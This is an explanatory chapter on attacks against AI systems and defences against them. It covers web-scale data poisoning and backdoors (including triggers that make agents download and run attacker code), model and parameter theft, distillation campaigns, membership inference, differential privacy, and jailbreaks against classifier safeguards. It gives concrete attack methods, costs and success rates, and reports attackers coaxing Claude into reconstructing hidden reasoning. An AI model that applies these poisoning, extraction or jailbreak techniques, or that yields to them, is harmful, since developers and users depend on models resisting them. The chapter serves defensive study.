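Most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do this and how much it would cost. They first examined ten large image datasets, most of them with captions. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of such datasets publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names have lapsed, so anyone can buy one and put a different picture at the old address.

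At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of the pictures in each dataset. For LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures, that is about 40,000. Older lists contain more lapsed domains, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released because its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

Carlini and colleagues bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025 per cent) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks using this method, but found none.

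Wikipedia, a common source of text for language models, is vulnerable in a different way, through well-timed edits. It forbids crawling of the live site and instead publishes a copy of all its articles twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but the copy keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when an article will be copied, and edit it just before. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get changes into 6.5 per cent of English articles this way. They did not account for bans or limits on rapid editing, so a real attacker would probably manage less.

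Wikipedia is only a small part of what a modern language model reads. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection. They studied comment sections instead, where an attacker can post automatically on thousands of unrelated sites. To avoid harming real sites, they worked with saved copies of 181,857 pages from a public web crawl. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of the pages, replaced them with planted text, and ran the pages through the tools that prepared Dolma 3. The chance that an attempt on a random page puts a poisoned document into the training data is

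P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the collection would have to try about 190,000 random pages, more than 6,000 of which would have comments. An automated program could do this. Some sites may block automated posting in ways that don't show in a saved page, so the true chance of success could be lower.

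### The 250-document experiment

Earlier experiments on pretraining had given the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount of data. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

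The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary texts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, roughly as the number of equally likely options for each token. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

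The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 250 documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from an existing checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained the finished model further on a small dataset) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

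One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which makes up for the extra clean data. Clean text may also do little to weaken a backdoor because it contains no examples of the trigger followed by normal text.

### Why a percentage is the wrong limit

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. As the training data grow, those 420,000 tokens become a smaller share of the total. The last column shows how many poisoned documents of average length could still get through a defence that reliably keeps poison below 0.001 per cent of all tokens.

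| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents allowed by a 0.001% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The defence protects the smallest model, because the attack on that model failed even with 100 documents. For the largest model, the defence lets through six times as many documents as the attack needs. To give the same protection, the permitted percentage would have to halve each time the training data doubled. A developer who assumed that an attacker needed 0.1 per cent of the data would make a similar mistake, because for the largest model that would be about 155,000 documents, which might seem too many for an outsider to plant.

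Percentages still make sense against an attacker who wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how far random poison raised a model's perplexity on clean text. If ε is the poisoned share and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, their results roughly fit

Δ ≈ C ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. In a simple theory, a is 2. The poison shifts the best parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss is almost flat around its minimum, so the damage grows with the square of the shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare, extreme examples in the data. Whatever the exact exponent, 250 documents do less general damage as the clean data grow.

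### From gibberish to commands

Souly and colleagues planted behaviours that would be of little use to an attacker, and Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes them as "low-stakes". The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and the required number of documents might not stay constant for larger models. They also didn't put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, which might have removed the backdoor.

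Later work supports the finding about counts in fine-tuning, but a more complicated behaviour required more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls (commands a model uses to operate other software) in a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 examples made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Without enough clean examples, the model also misbehaved when the trigger was absent. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs enough poisoned examples to plant the backdoor, but no more than the number of clean ones.

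Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous backdoor, which made the model download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program even after the model was in use. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poison, and then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer.

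Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that contains no instructions and has no effect on a clean model, but the attacker would have to place it in something the model reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on that company's computers. The largest model ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 10.5 per cent of prompts with the rare string and 92.7 per cent of prompts with the file path. The smallest model did so on only 13.1 per cent of prompts with the file path. The rates for a single attempt would be lower, but they argue that a widely used model gives an attacker many chances.

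The poison's effect also depended on its wording. Documents that imitated a conversation with the model had little effect, and the figure for the file path fell from 92.7 to 3.2 per cent. The successful documents were ordinary technical texts, such as notes on a software change, that stated as fact that a certain path triggers the command. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but does not remove a false belief.

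These results don't show that 250 documents are enough to make a model run malicious commands. In the lowest-dose test, which used 2,500 documents and the rare string and was run only once, the command appeared on 1.4 per cent of prompts. If all the documents were about the same length, the main experiments used roughly 500,000. Every model was also trained on the same amount of data, so the experiments did not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the data grow.

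### Hashes, snapshots and source records

A developer can try to stop poison before training by using cryptographic hashes, which guard against changes an attacker makes to a page after a dataset's maintainers have listed it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The maintainers publish a hash of every picture, and the download program discards any picture that doesn't match. Two of the older datasets already had hashes in 2022, but most of the programs people used to download those datasets didn't check the hashes.

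After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset, the program that had made about three quarters of the requests they logged. But three datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

Checking hashes gives essentially complete protection against an attacker who buys a lapsed domain after the maintainers have recorded the hashes, but it discards a lot of data. Of 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Most of the rest had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match them. Hashes of either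 kind don't help if the page was already malicious when the maintainers listed it, as with a planted comment.

Changing the timing of snapshots stops the Wikipedia attacker from planning an edit for just before the program copies the article. If the program copied articles in random order over a day, and editors took an average of 2.5 hours to undo a malicious edit, the chance of copying that edit would be 2.5/24, or about 10 per cent. Wikipedia could also hold each copy back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. Of the past edits that editors undid, they caught half within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, though these figures do not come from a trial. An attacker could still post the same edit repeatedly from several accounts, choose articles that few people watch, or make changes too subtle for an editor to notice. Researchers at Wikimedia,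 which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

Source records, often called data provenance, show where each piece of text came from, when the crawler collected it and who could have written it. They make it harder for an anonymous attacker to exploit a respectable website's reputation. Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. Removing all comments would block the attack they studied, but it would also remove a lot of genuine conversation, and an attacker could still publish their own pages. If a developer discovered an attack later, source records would also help them find other text from the same source, though undoing the damage might mean pretraining the model again.

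### Filtering

Filtering limits how much of the attacker's text reaches the model. Dolma 3's ordinary quality filters kept only 5.5 per cent of the pages with planted comments, so an attacker would have to plant about 18 times as many as without the filters. But the filters also kept only 7.2 per cent of pages with natural comments, so they removed the poisoned pages mostly because of page quality, not because of the poison.

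A developer can tolerate many false alarms, since discarding one clean document in a thousand does little harm. Missed poisoned documents are a bigger problem. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents and 250 are enough for the attack to work, a filter has to catch more than 97.5 per cent of them. Researchers have mostly tested filters on data with a much larger share of poison. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes a method for image data that kept the attack success rate below 5 per cent, but the method was slightly more likely to let poison through when 1 per cent of the data was poisoned than when 5 per cent was. Even 1 per cent is about 6,000 times the share that 250 documents make up in the training data of a 13-billion-parameter model. Reject On Negative Impact would be impractical at this scale because it trains new models to test each document.

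The form of the poison also affects how easy it is to filter. Some developers use another model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish documents but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. The technical notes that worked best for Hu and colleagues contain no gibberish and aren't formatted as conversations, so a filter has little to detect.

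### Later training on clean data

Training on clean data after the attack may undo the damage, although it doesn't reduce the attacker's capabilities. The evidence is mixed. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain their language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which a gibberish backdoor survived post-training, though the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data.

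Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences mostly faded after fine-tuning on clean data. They trained models on poisoned text that favoured one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training data raised the preference for the attacker's choice from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced it to 54.0 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for a clean model. The effect persisted less in larger models.

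Hu and colleagues found the opposite. With the file path as trigger, the backdoor's success rate in their largest model was 92.0 per cent after the first stage of post-training and 92.7 per cent after the last, and larger models kept the backdoor better than smaller ones. A possible explanation is that instruction training changes how a model answers questions generally, including questions about cars, but rarely affects what it does after a specific trigger. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. For now, developers can't rely on ordinary post-training to remove a backdoor.

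### Testing a downloaded model

Many companies download a finished model instead of training one. They have to consider both an outsider who poisoned the developer's data and a developer or distributor who planted a backdoor. Hashes can confirm that a downloaded file is the one the developer released, but they don't show how the model behaves. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested defences with at most 5 per cent of the data poisoned, because an outsider has to stay unnoticed. A malicious developer can poison as much of the data as they like.

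Testing stops an attacker from passing off a poisoned model as a clean one, if the test can find the backdoor. Standard tests of ability don't find it. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues scored an average of 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3 per cent. Trying likely triggers is not much better, because a backdoor may need almost the exact trigger to activate. The models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned usually behaved normally even when the prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger.

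A test run before fine-tuning can miss a backdoor. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' models seldom produced the malicious command, because they hadn't yet learned the format for giving commands. The backdoor became visible only after fine-tuning on clean data. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded pretrained model should therefore repeat its tests afterwards, on an isolated computer. The tests should include the company's own file names and typical documents, since a trigger aimed at one company may never appear in a general test.

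Another approach is to compare the suspect model with models known to be clean or poisoned. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes a test for image classifiers in which an inspector trains a pool of both kinds and uses it to judge the model that a supplier delivers. For one experiment, the researchers built 50 models of each kind. Building such a pool for a language model with billions of parameters would cost far more, and the inspector would have to guess which kinds of backdoor to include. Even if the tests find nothing, the company can't be sure that the model is clean, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking the model's commands before a computer runs them, whatever prompted them.

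## Models and training data taken by theft or by queries

A company that downloads an open model gets its parameters. Most leading developers instead keep their parameters on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which receives queries from customers' software and returns the model's answers. An outsider may want to copy such a model's behaviour, find out what was in its training data, or steal its parameters. The first two require only queries. Stealing all the parameters of a large model usually requires a break-in or an insider. Even if the developer prevents that, every answer still reveals some of the model's behaviour.

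### Solving for a model's parameters

If a model is simple enough, an attacker can calculate its parameters from its answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), by Tramèr and others, demonstrated this on prediction services run by BigML and Amazon. One of the targets was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of n features into a probability p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

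If the service returns p exactly, the attacker can calculate the left side, and the only unknowns are the n weights and the constant b. Each query gives one linear equation. The attacker therefore needs n + 1 queries, chosen so that no equation follows from the others.

Suppose the bank turns its fraud classifier into a logistic regression with the same four weights and a constant of −3, and a partner company can query it. The partner can work out all four weights and the constant with five queries. The first is a payment of $0 at home, from a known device and a brand-new account, and each of the other four changes a different feature of that payment.

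| Query | Probability of fraud | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payment | 0.0474 | −3.0 | The constant is −3 |
| Amount of $100 | 0.0691 | −2.6 | Each $100 adds 0.4 |
| New device | 0.2689 | −1.0 | A new device adds 2 |
| Merchant abroad | 0.1824 | −1.5 | A foreign merchant adds 1.5 |
| Account one year old | 0.0293 | −3.5 | Each year subtracts 0.5 |

Coarser outputs make this only slightly harder. If the bank rounds the probabilities to whole per cents, the same five queries give weights of 0.36, 1.95, 1.43 and −0.53. If it returns only "accept" or "refuse", the attacker can look for the amount at which the answer changes. This amount is $750 for the first payment and $250 with a new device, so a new device has the same effect as an extra $500. The attacker needs four such amounts, and finding each to the nearest dollar takes about ten queries. The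 total rises from 5 queries to about 40, which is still too few for a query limit to prevent.

Neural networks take far more queries to copy. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) cites an average of 54,100 queries to perfectly copy a network with only 20 hidden units. It adds that a perfect copy may not be worth the effort, since owners often adjust their models daily.

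### One layer of a production language model

Nobody has solved for all the parameters of a large language model in this way, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer. A language model summarises the text so far in a list of d numbers, h, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W h.

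If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and d is 1,024, each answer contains 50,000 scores, all computed from the same 1,024 numbers. If an attacker collects the scores for a few thousand prompts, every new list after the first 1,024 independent ones will be a combination of earlier lists. The attacker can learn d by counting the independent lists, and can also recover W from them, apart from a change of coordinates that does not affect the scores.

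Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final projection matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that the models' hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found the hidden dimension of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The attack did not reveal the rest of each model, so it did not produce a working copy.

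The APIs returned the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but they also let customers raise the score of any token. An attacker could therefore raise each token in turn until the API returned its probability, then work out its original score. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to make the attack harder. Coarser outputs were a good defence here because a provider can stop customers from using the two functions together without changing the text they receive.

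The provider doesn't have that option when the output is the product. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Customers use these numbers for search, so the provider has to return them. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes training copies of embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere for under $300. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because it was based on a variant of BERT, an open model. The attacker could guess this from a component Cohere had published, and start the copy from the same base.

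### Copying by distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) uses "adversarial distillation" for copying that often involves covert access and breaks the teacher's terms of use. The student learns the teacher's abilities but not necessarily its safeguards. The student can be trained without the teacher's parameters and can have a different internal design.

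The most valuable outputs are chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, because they show a student model how to reach the answer. Developers usually hide or summarise this reasoning, but an attacker may ask the model to write out its steps, to criticise someone else's reasoning, or to explain how it would grade an answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that all these requests also have harmless uses, so a provider can seldom recognise an attack from one query.

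Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all described large copying campaigns in 2026. The figures and attributions below are the companies' own claims.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini models. The prompts told Gemini to keep its reasoning in the user's language, apparently to copy its abilities in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. The report doesn't name a company behind the attack or say how many accounts the attackers used. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) points out that the report is Google's assessment of threats to its own products.

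On the same day, 12 February, OpenAI wrote to a US House committee about the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through intermediaries that hid their source, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters. In the letter, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said Chinese companies had moved beyond copying reasoning to methods that also generate and clean data on a large scale. The article also notes that the American companies face accusations of training on other people's work without permission.

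Anthropic gave the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and over 23 million to Moonshot.

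Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, shared payment methods, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Some of Moonshot's requests carried details that matched the public profiles of senior staff, and MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. This is a plausible basis for attribution, but Anthropic hasn't published the records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and argues in the same post that the attacks strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China.

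Counts of exchanges also don't measure how much anyone copied. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, passed off the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi, and saved at least part of this traffic for training. Anthropic also attributes three million exchanges over ten days to Zhipu, which it says used most of them to clean up outputs it had already collected. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts to siphon* quotes Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, calling the gains "meaningful", but reports that the company could not quantify them precisely.

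*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the accusations. It named six companies and called distillation the core of their strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 had appeared. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

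### Why a limit on each account fails

If a provider allows each account L queries a day, an attacker who wants N queries within T days needs N/(L × T) accounts. A stricter limit therefore only increases the number of accounts the attacker needs. Anthropic reported that one proxy network, a service that resells access to models, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, that network could send two million queries a day, or 16 million in eight days.

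The provider can't lower the limit much further without hurting honest customers, since a programmer's coding assistant may send hundreds of requests in a day. Dividing the figures in Anthropic's September report gives the average load on each account.

| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Peak day | About 860 |
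| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | Ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Ten days | Under 6 |

A limit of 100 a day would have forced Alibaba and Zhipu to find more accounts, but it might not have affected Xiaomi and Moonshot. A limit of five a day, low enough to affect Moonshot, would make the service almost useless to everyone else.

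Limits work better if accounts are expensive. Suppose an account costs an attacker $1 when it requires only an email address and a disposable payment card, and $50 when it requires a convincing identity document. With the document requirement, 20,000 accounts cost $1 million instead of $20,000. Anthropic says it can require suspicious customers to verify their identity. But the proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers, who may already have passed such checks.

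### Monitoring, altered answers and watermarks

A provider can also look for groups of linked accounts. If 5,000 accounts that share payment methods each send six similar prompts, no single account looks unusual, but the 30,000 prompts together do. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. The comparison helps because no single company sees all the traffic of an attacker who spreads queries over several of them.

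Attackers can adapt to this too. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group. Proxy services mix distillation requests with unrelated ones, and the requests that Moonshot forwarded looked genuine because they came from real customers. Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A buyer of transcripts sends no queries, so account monitoring can detect only the sellers.

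Making the answers less useful is therefore an important second defence. Anthropic returns a summary of Claude's reasoning with a code that its systems use to look up the full version later in the conversation. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these codes, opened new conversations and persuaded Claude to turn the codes back into the full reasoning. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the company reused the successful ones in a larger attack.

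The US agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected attackers, and Google says it has defences that can make a student model worse. An honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would then unknowingly pay for worse answers. The agencies add that the Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect to spot such countermeasures.

A watermark makes copying easier to prove afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. The provider makes its model slightly favour certain words according to a secret rule, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text that readers don't notice. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained on such text can pick up a detectable trace of the pattern, even when only 5 per cent of its training text is watermarked. However, Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that an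 attacker could remove the trace by paraphrasing the text before training or by correcting the trained model's word choices afterwards.

### Finding out who is in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, membership reveals the diagnosis. The attack works because models usually have a slightly lower loss on their training records than on new ones.

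A low loss by itself is only weak evidence that a text was in the training data, since some texts are easy for any model to predict. The strongest attacks therefore train reference models, some on data that includes the text and some on data that doesn't. Suppose the text's loss is typically 2.6 under models that never saw it and 2.2 under models that did, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the loss under the target model is 2.1, that loss is about 20 times as likely if the text was in the training data as if it wasn't.

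Language models are harder targets because pretraining usually uses each text only once or a few times. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), trained reference models with up to a billion parameters on more than 20 billion tokens. The attacks beat guessing, but in realistic settings they ranked a random training text above a random new one less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Few attackers could afford to train the reference models. The result is an average, so some unusual records may be much easier to recognise.

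If a model has memorised a text, an attacker can sometimes extract the text itself, as well as learn that it was in the training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce some whole books almost word for word. Famous books probably appear many times in web data, in full or in quotations, so this result is weak evidence about whether an attacker could extract a private letter that appears once.

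### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record, whatever attack they use. A training algorithm M that makes some random choices satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

With a small ε, training produces almost the same distribution of models whether or not the record was in the data, so the finished model can't reveal much about it. The term δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails. If δ is negligible and the attacker starts with even odds that a record was in the data, the model can raise the attacker's confidence to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). That is 73 per cent for ε = 1, 88 per cent for ε = 2 and 99.97 per cent for ε = 8, so the guarantee at ε = 8 is very weak.

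The limit holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm, the finished parameters and every other record, or has planted some of those records, so it needs no assumption about queries or accounts. But it does not stop anyone from copying the model's behaviour, stealing the original data from a server or getting an assistant to leak a document it has been given to read. The limit also covers only one record at a time. If the same secret appears in four records, a guarantee with ε = 2 weakens to ε = 8.

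The usual way to achieve this is to change how training uses gradients. The algorithm shortens the gradient g_i of each example to a maximum length C, adds noise and averages over a batch of B examples:

update = (1/B) [ Σ g_i min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + noise ], with noise drawn from N(0, σ²C²I).

If C is 1, an example with a gradient of length 5 has only a fifth of its normal influence, and the noise hides much of what remains. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise but require more computation.

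Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters released in September 2025, shows how much ability a model can lose when it is trained with differential privacy. Google trained it from scratch with ε of at most 2, counting each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record, and found no detectable memorisation. Google put its general ability at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, it answered about 11 per cent correctly, compared with about 40 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size that Google trained without the guarantee. A large loss on this test is unsurprising, because the guarantee limits what a model can learn from only one or two sequences, whether they contain a public fact or a private detail.

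### Stealing the parameters

Differential privacy and query limits don't protect the file that contains the model's parameters. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, identified 38 ways to steal this file. They also proposed five levels of security, each matched to a level of attacker. A system at security level 3, for instance, should probably stop attackers up to level 3.

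| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state institutions on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
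| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The controls a developer needs depend on the level of attacker it chooses to defend against. For the first two levels, it can rely on measures that any careful company uses, such as prompt software updates and strong login checks. At level 3 it also has to consider its own staff as possible attackers, so it should keep the parameters on a few monitored systems, let fewer people read them, and check for insider threats. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that some developers still keep parameters on researchers' laptops, which is hard to reconcile with level 3.

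For the highest security levels, the RAND report recommends isolated networks, hardware that protects the parameters even while the model is running, and physical limits on how fast data can leave. If a model's parameters take up a terabyte, a thief with a connection of one gigabyte a second could copy them in 17 minutes. At one megabyte a second, the theft would take over 11 days, which gives the developer time to notice it. The slower connection could still carry about 250,000 tokens of answers a second at four bytes each, so the limit would not block any distillation queries.

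These controls also slow down the researchers who need to work with the parameters. Nevo and colleagues judged that level 5 was out of reach for companies in 2024 and would take years of work and help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later proposed a national programme to reach it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun turning the level into a standard for data centres, which they want to be compatible with productive research. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework also uses the RAND scale, recommending a level for models with particular dangerous capabilities.

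RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scale to research ideas, such as a better way to train a model. It lists 44 ways to steal them and again proposes five levels. A limit on outgoing data does little to protect an idea, because an employee can pass it on in a short conversation.

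## Chatbot safeguards tested against their own users

The attacker in this case is a user who wants help that the provider forbids, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. The user can send any text and read the answers, but can't see or change the model's parameters, training data or safeguards. Someone who steals the parameters can run the model without the provider's safeguards, but this user has to get past them. NIST calls the user's goal misuse and the method a jailbreak.

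Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but users have always found ways round it. In 2025, Anthropic added a separate defence called Constitutional Classifiers, which checks the text going into and out of the model.

### Narrowing the attacker's goal

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks rather than prevent every forbidden answer. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. The team was most worried about people without scientific training who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person needs specific instructions for many steps and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works on one question in three is of little use to them.

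Occasional leaks matter less under this attacker model because the attacker needs a detailed answer at every step of a process. In a simplified version of Sharma and colleagues' calculation, an attacker with a 60 per cent chance of getting each answer has a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, chance of completing ten steps. For 20 steps, the chance is about 0.004 per cent. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker can't fill the gaps from a textbook or another chatbot. The researchers present their model as an illustration, not an estimate.

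The narrower goal makes the defence easier to build and its tests easier to pass. The classifiers only have to recognise a few subjects that most customers never ask about, so they can be strict without refusing many ordinary requests.

Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog that a jailbreak would still reveal worrying gaps even if it worked on only some of the questions. A defence that blocks half of the answers hinders an attacker who needs twenty correct ones in a row, but not an attacker who needs one piece of malicious code. The distinction between partial and universal jailbreaks came up again in June 2026, when Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model. The company described the jailbreak that had prompted a response from the US government as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

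### From written rules to a blocked answer

The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, written in ordinary language. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Listing the permitted kinds helps stop the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions chemistry.

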